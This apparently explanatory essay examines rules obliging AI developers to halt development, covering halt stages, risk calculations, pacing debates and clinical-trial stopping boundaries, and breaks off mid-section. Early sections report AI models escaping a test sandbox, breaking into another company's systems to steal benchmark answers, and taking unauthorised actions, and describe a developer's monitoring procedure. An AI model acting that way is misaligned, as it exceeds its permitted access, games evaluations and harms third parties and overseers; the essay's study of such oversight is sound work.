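# When an AI developer should be obliged to halt development, and who decides

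## What a halt rule is and what it can stop

A halt rule requires work on an artificial intelligence (AI) model to stop once a stated condition is met, and to stay stopped until someone has shown that it can continue. The work may be training the model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to the public. Halt rules matter mainly for frontier developers, the companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) whose models are among the most capable that exist. Several of these companies have adopted halt rules as voluntary policies, which they can change. The European Union has a rule that allows a developer to proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

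Until 2026, halt rules were mostly promises. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests, and both companies then stopped part of their training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns. A few weeks earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. These halts came at different stages, during training and after release, and what a halt can prevent depends a good deal on when it happens.

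### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large network of simple processing units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights and turn the result into a product. Developers first collect and clean the data. In the next stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has not yet been adapted to a purpose.

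In later training, called post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results and penalises bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Reinforcement learning matters particularly for halts because at this stage the model may be writing and running code, or using tools connected to a network. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted such training runs and its own staff's use of frontier models as its highest-risk work, because both can combine advanced capabilities with access to sensitive systems.

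The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests, and deploys the system. Deployment may be internal, for the company's own staff and research, or external. A company can release a model externally by selling access while keeping the weights private, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The stages overlap, since staff often work with early versions of a model during training and developers keep adjusting it after release.

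### Where a halt can fall

The earliest possible halt is a decision not to start training. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and testing to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved. A halt at this point can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but the decision has to rest on a forecast because there is no finished model to examine.

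A developer can pause some or all of a model's training after it has begun. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, for models it had not yet released. These environments are artificial settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring tools.

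Sometimes a developer has to halt testing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, while being evaluated on a security benchmark, broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the benchmark's answers. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after incidents of its own. Halting tests has a drawback, because developers also rely on them to find out whether a model is dangerous.

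A halt on internal use stops a company's own staff from using a working model. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

The halts that the public notices come last, when a model is about to be released or is already in use. A developer can delay a release, as OpenAI had to do with the full version of GPT-5.6 when US officials became worried about its capabilities. It can also recall a model already in use. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying meant disabling both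 models for every customer. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. The recall worked because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall it this way, because other people hold copies.

### Why a halt on release leaves internal use untouched

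A rule that forbids only release leaves a developer free to keep using the model itself. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes internal deployment as a developer making a model available for use within its own organization, and notes that this can last for the model's entire lifetime. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which was apparently more powerful than its top Mythos model. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A ban on releasing Model 2 would therefore have required no change from Anthropic.

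A ban on release leaves two dangers in place. First, a model can do harm from inside the company. The Hugging Face breach came out of OpenAI's internal testing, and one of the models involved had no planned release. Second, developers can use their best models to design and train the next ones. Pistillo singles out this use because capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A ban on release wouldn't stop this, and might speed it up if computing power that would have served customers goes to research instead.

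*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. California has since required large frontier developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, though a duty to manage a risk is weaker than a duty to stop. A fair objection to stopping internal use outright is that the people who would make a model safe need to work with it. OpenAI addressed this in the summer of 2026 by ranking its paused work and moving research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) into the new, more secure environments first.

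### The five parts of a halt rule

A company can stop a training run at any time, but a halt rule must set out in advance when it has to stop. The rule needs five parts: a trigger, evidence, someone who decides, a consequence for ignoring the rule, and a restart condition.

The trigger is the condition that calls for the halt. It may be a capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems, an amount of computing power, or a level of risk. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different decisions need different kinds of threshold, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Some triggers refer to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A model could be quite able to help an attacker and still carry a low residual risk if its filters work. Residual risk also depends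 on the stage of development, since a filter on customers' requests doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves during training.

Somebody then has to produce evidence that the trigger has been met, preferably evidence that outsiders can check, and somebody has to decide whether it justifies a halt. How often a rule stops development depends heavily on what happens when the decider is unsure. Under OpenAI's monitoring procedure of August 2026, automated detectors scan a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have thirty minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. If the activity could instead continue until somebody proved the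 alarm real, the same people with the same evidence would halt it far less often.

The consequence is the penalty a person or company faces for ignoring the rule, whether a fine, a lost licence, dismissal, or at least public exposure. OpenAI announced no penalty for a team that lets a flagged run continue. A halt without a restart condition tends to end when the people who called it lose patience. Much of OpenAI's paused work could resume once engineers had moved it into environments that met the new security standard, which is a condition somebody can check. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* noted that Anthropic did not say when its pause on external tests would end.

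The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was, at least by Anthropic's account, a halt imposed without a rule. The government had legal authority to issue it, but its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic had only verbal evidence of a narrow technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. The company complied but objected. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process with clear, technically grounded criteria. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a similar complaint about the companies' own pauses. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc slowdowns.

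### Halts, pacing and bans

Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping work altogether, though people in the industry also use the word for temporary stops. OpenAI described its two-week stop as pacing, and *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a temporary pause as the simplest way to pace. The group's other options are closer to the strict sense. A government could require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Or it could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Work continues under both arrangements, so nobody has to certify that it may resume. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies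 asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

Unlike a halt, a permanent ban has no restart condition, though the difference can be small. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a halt of at least six months. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. On paper that is still a halt, because it has conditions for ending, but they are demanding enough that it could last indefinitely.

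### From the open letter to Seoul

The March 2023 letter gathered nearly 32,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

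The proposal's main weakness as a halt rule was its trigger. "More powerful than GPT-4" sets a level of capability without identifying what is dangerous about it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 plan for AI companies to stop together, similarly pointed out that the calls for a moratorium were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. The letter also left it unclear whether work could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished. OpenAI, for one, did not stop. Support grew instead for a conditional halt. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

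Companies began to write that idea into policy the same year. Anthropic promised to stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic has since dropped its pledge. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, prepared for the first international AI safety summit that November, described the general method as "responsible capability scaling", in which developers assess the risks and set thresholds in advance.

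On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the same commitments were made by sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It is to develop and deploy further only if it assesses "that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, has the same wording. In it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks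 until they can make them safe.

The promise covers developing as well as deploying, so it applies even to a model that is never released. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges its own residual risk. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains the change. The text contains no penalty, and Bengio added that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitment.

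A public swimming pool can have a fairly complete halt rule for thunderstorms. The trigger is a storm close enough to be dangerous, and the evidence is thunder, which swimmers can hear. The lifeguard on duty decides when to clear the pool, even if the manager selling tickets would rather keep it open. A swimmer who refuses to get out forfeits the day's admission, and a lifeguard who fails to enforce the rule is fired. People may go back into the water after thirty minutes without thunder, and each new clap restarts the count.

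## When stopping is worth its cost

Halting a frontier model for six months could lose a company billions of dollars and its lead over rivals, and could delay any discoveries the model would have made for everyone else. Somebody therefore has to calculate whether the danger justifies these losses. Clearing a swimming pool during a storm doesn't require that calculation, because the swimmers lose little by waiting half an hour.

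### The basic calculation

A halt is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do, is greater than the harm done by the delay. For example, if halting for six months of safety work would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%, the fall is half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. The halt is then worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay.

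Only the size of the drop in the risk of catastrophe matters here, so going from 20% to 19.5% also gives 200. If six months' work lowers the risk from 2% to only 1.9%, the catastrophe has to be 1,000 times as bad as the delay to justify stopping. If the work lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, 20 times as bad is enough.

The probability has to cover the whole future, including the time after work resumes. A developer that stops for six months and then continues exactly as before has postponed the danger without reducing it. How far the probability falls therefore depends on what people do during the pause, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

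Gan, an economist, modelled a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. If the company develops at full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI is 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety and only then follows its original development path, with spare computing power still going to safety. The chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. That reduction in risk would justify the delay even if the catastrophe were only one and a half times as bad as the delay. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, though, the same reduction could take years longer.

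A pause also leaves some danger in place. Gan distinguishes the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the risk of operating existing models, which continues every month.

### What the delay costs

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In his model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at six times what a person consumes in a year, roughly the figure for the United States. At a risk of 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. At 2%, the loss is 12%, so society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but either would be hard to rule out.

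Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop using the AI, because life becomes more valuable relative to extra income as people get richer. If extra income loses its value slowly, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If it loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative chance is 4%.

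In a second model, Jones calculated the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking for AI that raises annual growth from 2% to 10%. The number γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value.

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The figures in the right-hand column are much higher because longer lives, unlike extra money, do not quickly lose their value as people get richer. Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, so a risk below his limits can still justify a halt if a short delay would reduce it enough.

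*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the risk of waiting as well as the risk of launching superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. It compares launching to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If it added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

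Those limits assume a choice between now and never. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety research is fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of the cases he models, he would therefore develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

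In the 2% example, whether the halt is worth it depends on the assumed death rate. In Bostrom's model, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so about 1.25% of the people alive would die during a six-month delay, more than the 0.5% saved on average by cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. The actual death rate is lower. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 31 million in six months, or 0.4% of the world's population, whereas the reduction in risk saves 40 million people on average. At that death rate the halt is narrowly worth it, even if AI would have prevented every one of those deaths.

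Bostrom counts only people alive now, and among them the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all those lives. Even then, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to help only if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks, such as engineered diseases, that a safe superintelligence could reduce.

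### Total risk and marginal risk

So far we have treated AI development as one project, but a halt rule usually applies to one developer among several. Total risk is the chance that this developer's own models cause a catastrophe. Marginal risk is how much the developer raises the overall chance of a catastrophe, given what everyone else's models already make possible.

Suppose four companies sell models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and there is a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack this year, equally likely to involve any of the four. Each company's total risk is therefore 1%. If one company withdraws its model, most attackers will use another, and the overall chance might fall only to 3.9%, so that company's marginal risk is 0.1%. With a limit of 0.5%, the company has to halt under a total-risk test but may continue under a marginal-risk test. All four companies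 would pass the marginal-risk test, even though together they account for the whole 4%.

The argument that one company's halt achieves little if its rivals continue is much weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own models. If four companies each have an independent 2% chance of this, a halt by one lowers the chance that it happens at all by nearly two percentage points, because the rivals' models do not become more likely to escape.

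The AI Futures Project has suggested a total-risk test, in which outside assessors hold each company to a limit such as a 1% existential risk per month. By Gan's formula, that limit still allows a risk of about 11% over a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains in marginal terms why the company exists. He argues that a careful developer pulls others towards better practices, so overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative, and a marginal test would not stop it however dangerous its models were in absolute terms.

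Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. If so, Anthropic's marginal risk could be higher than its total risk. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check, which is a serious weakness in a marginal-risk test meant to bind the company. A total-risk test avoids that comparison, but it can stop a careful company while careless ones continue.

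### Stopping until safety is shown

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, companies have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, and humanity might not survive the first serious mistake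 with superintelligence.

They think it is risky to wait for clearer evidence before stopping, because a halt gets harder to enforce as chips spread and AI takes over more of the research. They accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian government. They also accept that it has to be international, since a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

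The main reply is that many people would die during a halt lasting decades. Removing a 10% risk of extinction entirely saves, on average, 10% of the people alive today. At current death rates, about 15% of them would die during a twenty-year halt. If superintelligence would have saved them, the halt would cause more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. Justifying so long a halt therefore requires a risk well above 10%, concern for future generations, or doubt that superintelligence would prevent those deaths. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% risk should be unacceptable, and their own account of alignment suggests the risk is higher.

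A halt might also never end. In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring a long slump that the field would struggle to recover from. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Her argument is convincing as a reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent, but less so as a reason to doubt that it could cause an unplanned delay of ten or twenty years.

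Bostrom lists ways a pause could increase the danger. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or chips and algorithms could keep improving so that capabilities jump when the pause ends. If a pause raises the probability of catastrophe, it is not worthwhile, even if the delay itself does no harm.

### Stopping only at agreed triggers

A rule with triggers imposes a halt, and the losses that come with it, only once there is evidence that the halt is needed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls preparing for such a halt "building the brakes", and thinks the case for having the option to halt is strong even for people who would not stop today. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

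Bostrom's models support the same conclusion. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests he imagines are crude and usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they still improve the expected result.

Triggers can also appeal to people who disagree about the future. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in 2026 that some disputes about slowing automated AI research are really about whether the automation will get very far. Sceptics can accept a limit on something they don't expect to happen. Fist and Khan would use rigorous analysis to set the thresholds, and would prepare now with measures that do little harm if the risk turns out to be small.

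Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must halt if outside auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. Westover compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may go over if the brakes are weaker than expected. These rules also miss some dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods before it has built anything dangerous. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas stopping now would show that the company means it.

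A lower trigger would address much of the braking problem, but not Westover's other main objection, that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If auditors must judge such cases anyway, under heavy commercial pressure, they may approve dangerous models. Westover admits that they could also pause development for too long.

### Slowing down without stopping

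*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that companies keep training models but improve them more slowly. Amodei thinks the pause that the 2023 open letter called for made little sense, because its supporters had no good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to solve alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

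In terms of the calculation, Amodei is claiming that a month of delay now lowers the probability more than it would have in 2023. That is plausible for alignment research, and fits Bostrom's expectation that safety work speeds up once researchers have the real system, but it is less plausible for everything else. The 2023 letter proposed using the time for shared safety protocols and outside audits, which people could have begun designing without better models. Amodei also counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too. His objection could also be made every year, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's.

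Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He accepts that the attacks hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that more capable agents with the same tendencies could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control their agents, and that the problem is not confined to one company. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on abilities the agents did not have. They also gave engineers specific faults to fix, which strengthens the case for short stops more than for very long ones.

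Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that slowing down avoids the blunder of halting and later resuming from a worse position, but that nobody has settled what slowing down would mean in practice. Critics who want stronger measures say it would gain too little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) examines one measure Amodei favours, a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a new model to improve its successors. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a stricter measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that goes into improving capabilities, would gain about a year.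 They expect even that to be too little by itself.

These are rough estimates from people who already favour a long slowdown, but Amodei has not shown that a year or two is enough either. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Amodei is proposing the slowdown while running the company that is winning.

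### No obligation to halt

People who oppose any duty to halt rely on some mix of lost benefits, foreign rivals and doubt about the risk. The benefits could be enormous. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay is therefore harmful, but that harm is already part of the calculation, and a large enough reduction in risk can outweigh it.

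The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), warns that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A halt may increase the risk if a less careful rival takes the lead during it. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn from American models, and could steal American methods, so slowing American companies would slow China too. Gan reports its estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a much stronger argument against one country halting for several years than against it halting for a few months.

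One can reasonably doubt the risk itself. Fist and Khan mention that shortages of computing power or data could hold back automated AI research, and that success in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. But a sceptic who rejects every possible obligation to stop has to be confident that no future evidence could justify stopping. Carlsmith argues that if people admit there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by restraining AI, and still oppose restraint, they are in effect saying of those scenarios that "our plan is to die". Doubt about the risk is a better argument for setting a high threshold for stopping than for having no obligation at all. Even Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

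## How medical trials calculate when to stop

Medical researchers have spent decades developing rules for when to stop an experiment, and these are far more exact than those of AI companies. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a new treatment and which join a control group that gets the standard treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results several times as they come in over months or years. Once one treatment is clearly better, continuing the trial means giving some patients the worse one. But a trial that stops too soon may give the wrong answer, so statisticians calculate in advance how strong the evidence must be at each review to justify stopping.

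### Why repeated looks mislead

Even if a drug does nothing, the two groups in a trial will differ a little by luck. Statisticians measure the difference in standard errors. One standard error is roughly the difference that luck typically produces. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. With a useless drug, luck produces a result that extreme 5% of the time.

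That 5% is correct only for a single look. A researcher who looks five times and stops at the first significant result has five chances of a false alarm. If the looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The true figure is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, which makes the results correlated. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) give 14.2% for five evenly spaced looks, 19.3% for ten and 24.8% for twenty. With unlimited looks, the chance reaches 100%.

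### Stopping boundaries

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at about 5%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* traces the method to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose test for quality control in wartime factories continued until the data gave a definite answer. Wald's test never caught on in medicine, possibly because a trial could go on for ever if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. Later statisticians planned a limited number of looks and gave each one a stopping boundary, the value that a result must pass for the trial to stop. These are the main boundaries for a trial with five evenly spaced looks, in standard errors:

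| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. A useless drug would cross it by chance at any one look about 1.6% of the time, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes early stopping very hard and keeps the final test close to the usual one. At look *k* of five, it is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). That is 4.56 at the first look, which a useless drug would exceed by chance about five times in a million. Haybittle-Peto, the simplest method, sets one very strict limit for every early look (3.29 standard errors, or a 1-in-1,000 result, though some trials use 3) and leaves the final test at the usual 1.96. The overall chance of a false alarm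 is then slightly above 5%.

If a drug is 2.8 standard errors ahead at the second look, a trial using Pocock's boundary stops, while trials using O'Brien-Fleming or Haybittle-Peto continue. If the drug finishes only 2.2 standard errors ahead, it succeeds under those two rules but fails under Pocock's. Researchers can make up for Pocock's harder final test by recruiting more patients. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and calculated that it would have needed 838 patients under a Pocock-type rule and 702 under an O'Brien-Fleming one. A review that Pocock later co-wrote, DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), explains that the O'Brien-Fleming approach became popular because it is cautious early on, when results are least stable, and makes the final test only slightly harder to pass.

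These boundaries assume evenly spaced looks, but committees meet on calendar dates, and the number of deaths between meetings varies. Lan and DeMets developed error spending, which, as *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* explains, removes the need to fix the number or timing of looks in advance. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a curve that sets how much of the 5% chance of a false alarm the trial may have used by the time any given share of the expected deaths has occurred. At each look, they set the boundary to use exactly the amount the curve has added since the last look. Under a curve that imitates O'Brien-Fleming, the trial has used about 0.3 of its 5 percentage points when half the expected deaths have occurred, and 1.9 points when three-quarters have. The committee can add a look whenever it needs one, although the 5% guarantee weakens if the results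 so far are what prompted the extra look.

### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because it has little chance of succeeding. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability, given the results so far, that the treatment would show a significant benefit if the trial ran to its planned end. In the trial protocol *Efficacy of a needle-free blood collection device (PIVO Pro)*, the committee considers stopping if conditional power is below 20% after two-thirds of the planned patients have joined.

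The choice of stopping rule can decide whether a trial continues. In the myeloma reanalysis, the measure was the rate at which the disease worsened or patients died on the new treatment, divided by the rate on the old one, so a lower number favored the new treatment. At the second look, the O'Brien-Fleming design would have stopped the trial for futility at 0.88 or above. The result was 0.87, so the trial would have continued. The Pocock design set the limit at 0.85, and a result of 0.88 would have ended the trial.

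Stopping a trial for futility leaves open whether the treatment is harmful or merely useless, which matters if doctors already believe in it. A small trial had suggested that vesnarinone, a heart-failure drug, cut deaths by more than half. In a larger trial of 3,833 patients, the committee let the trial continue after it saw that the drug was extremely unlikely to prove beneficial, and stopped it only when the harm was clear. By then 292 patients had died on the higher dose and 242 on placebo, in groups of nearly equal size. DeMets, Pocock and Julian say that continuing gave a more definitive result. Some of the patients who died would probably have lived if the trial had stopped for futility.

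### Why boundaries for harm are looser

Trials usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure, the boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at every early look, while the boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. Doctors need much stronger evidence to adopt a new drug than to reject one. A committee is also unlikely to let patients keep dying while it gathers as much evidence of harm as it would require for benefit.

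A looser boundary causes more false alarms, and early signs of harm often fade. Stopping at the first bad sign would have given doctors the wrong answer in two trials. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of atenolol after heart attacks in which deaths were at first two standard errors higher on the drug than in the control group. The committee let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients the drug reduced deaths by 15%. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in about 2,700 women with heart disease, the hormone group had 1.8 times the control group's risk of further heart disease after one year. By four years the risks were the same.

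### How dose-escalation trials stop

The first trials of a cancer drug in people usually have no control group. Researchers want to know how much patients can tolerate, so they start with a low dose and raise it in steps. In the traditional "3+3" design, three patients take the first dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and researchers raise it only if none of them has one. If two patients on the same dose have serious side effects, researchers stop raising the dose and normally go back to the one below.

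This rule avoids a long wait for statistical significance, but it is crude. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients passes 17% of the time, and one that seriously harms a tenth of them fails 9% of the time. Bayesian designs use more of the information by updating a probability after each patient. *Analysis of phase II methodologies for single-arm clinical trials with multiple endpoints* sets out the standard calculation, which combines earlier beliefs about the rate of side effects with the number seen so far. If researchers start with no view about the rate and three of the first five patients have serious side effects, the probability that the true rate is above 30% is 93%. A trial with a limit of, for example, 90% could stop there.

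### The heart drugs that killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who do are about four times as likely to die. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats very well, believing this would save lives. In 1987 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether these two drugs and a third, moricizine, did save lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could enter the main trial, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. The plan was to enrol 4,400 patients and follow them for three years.

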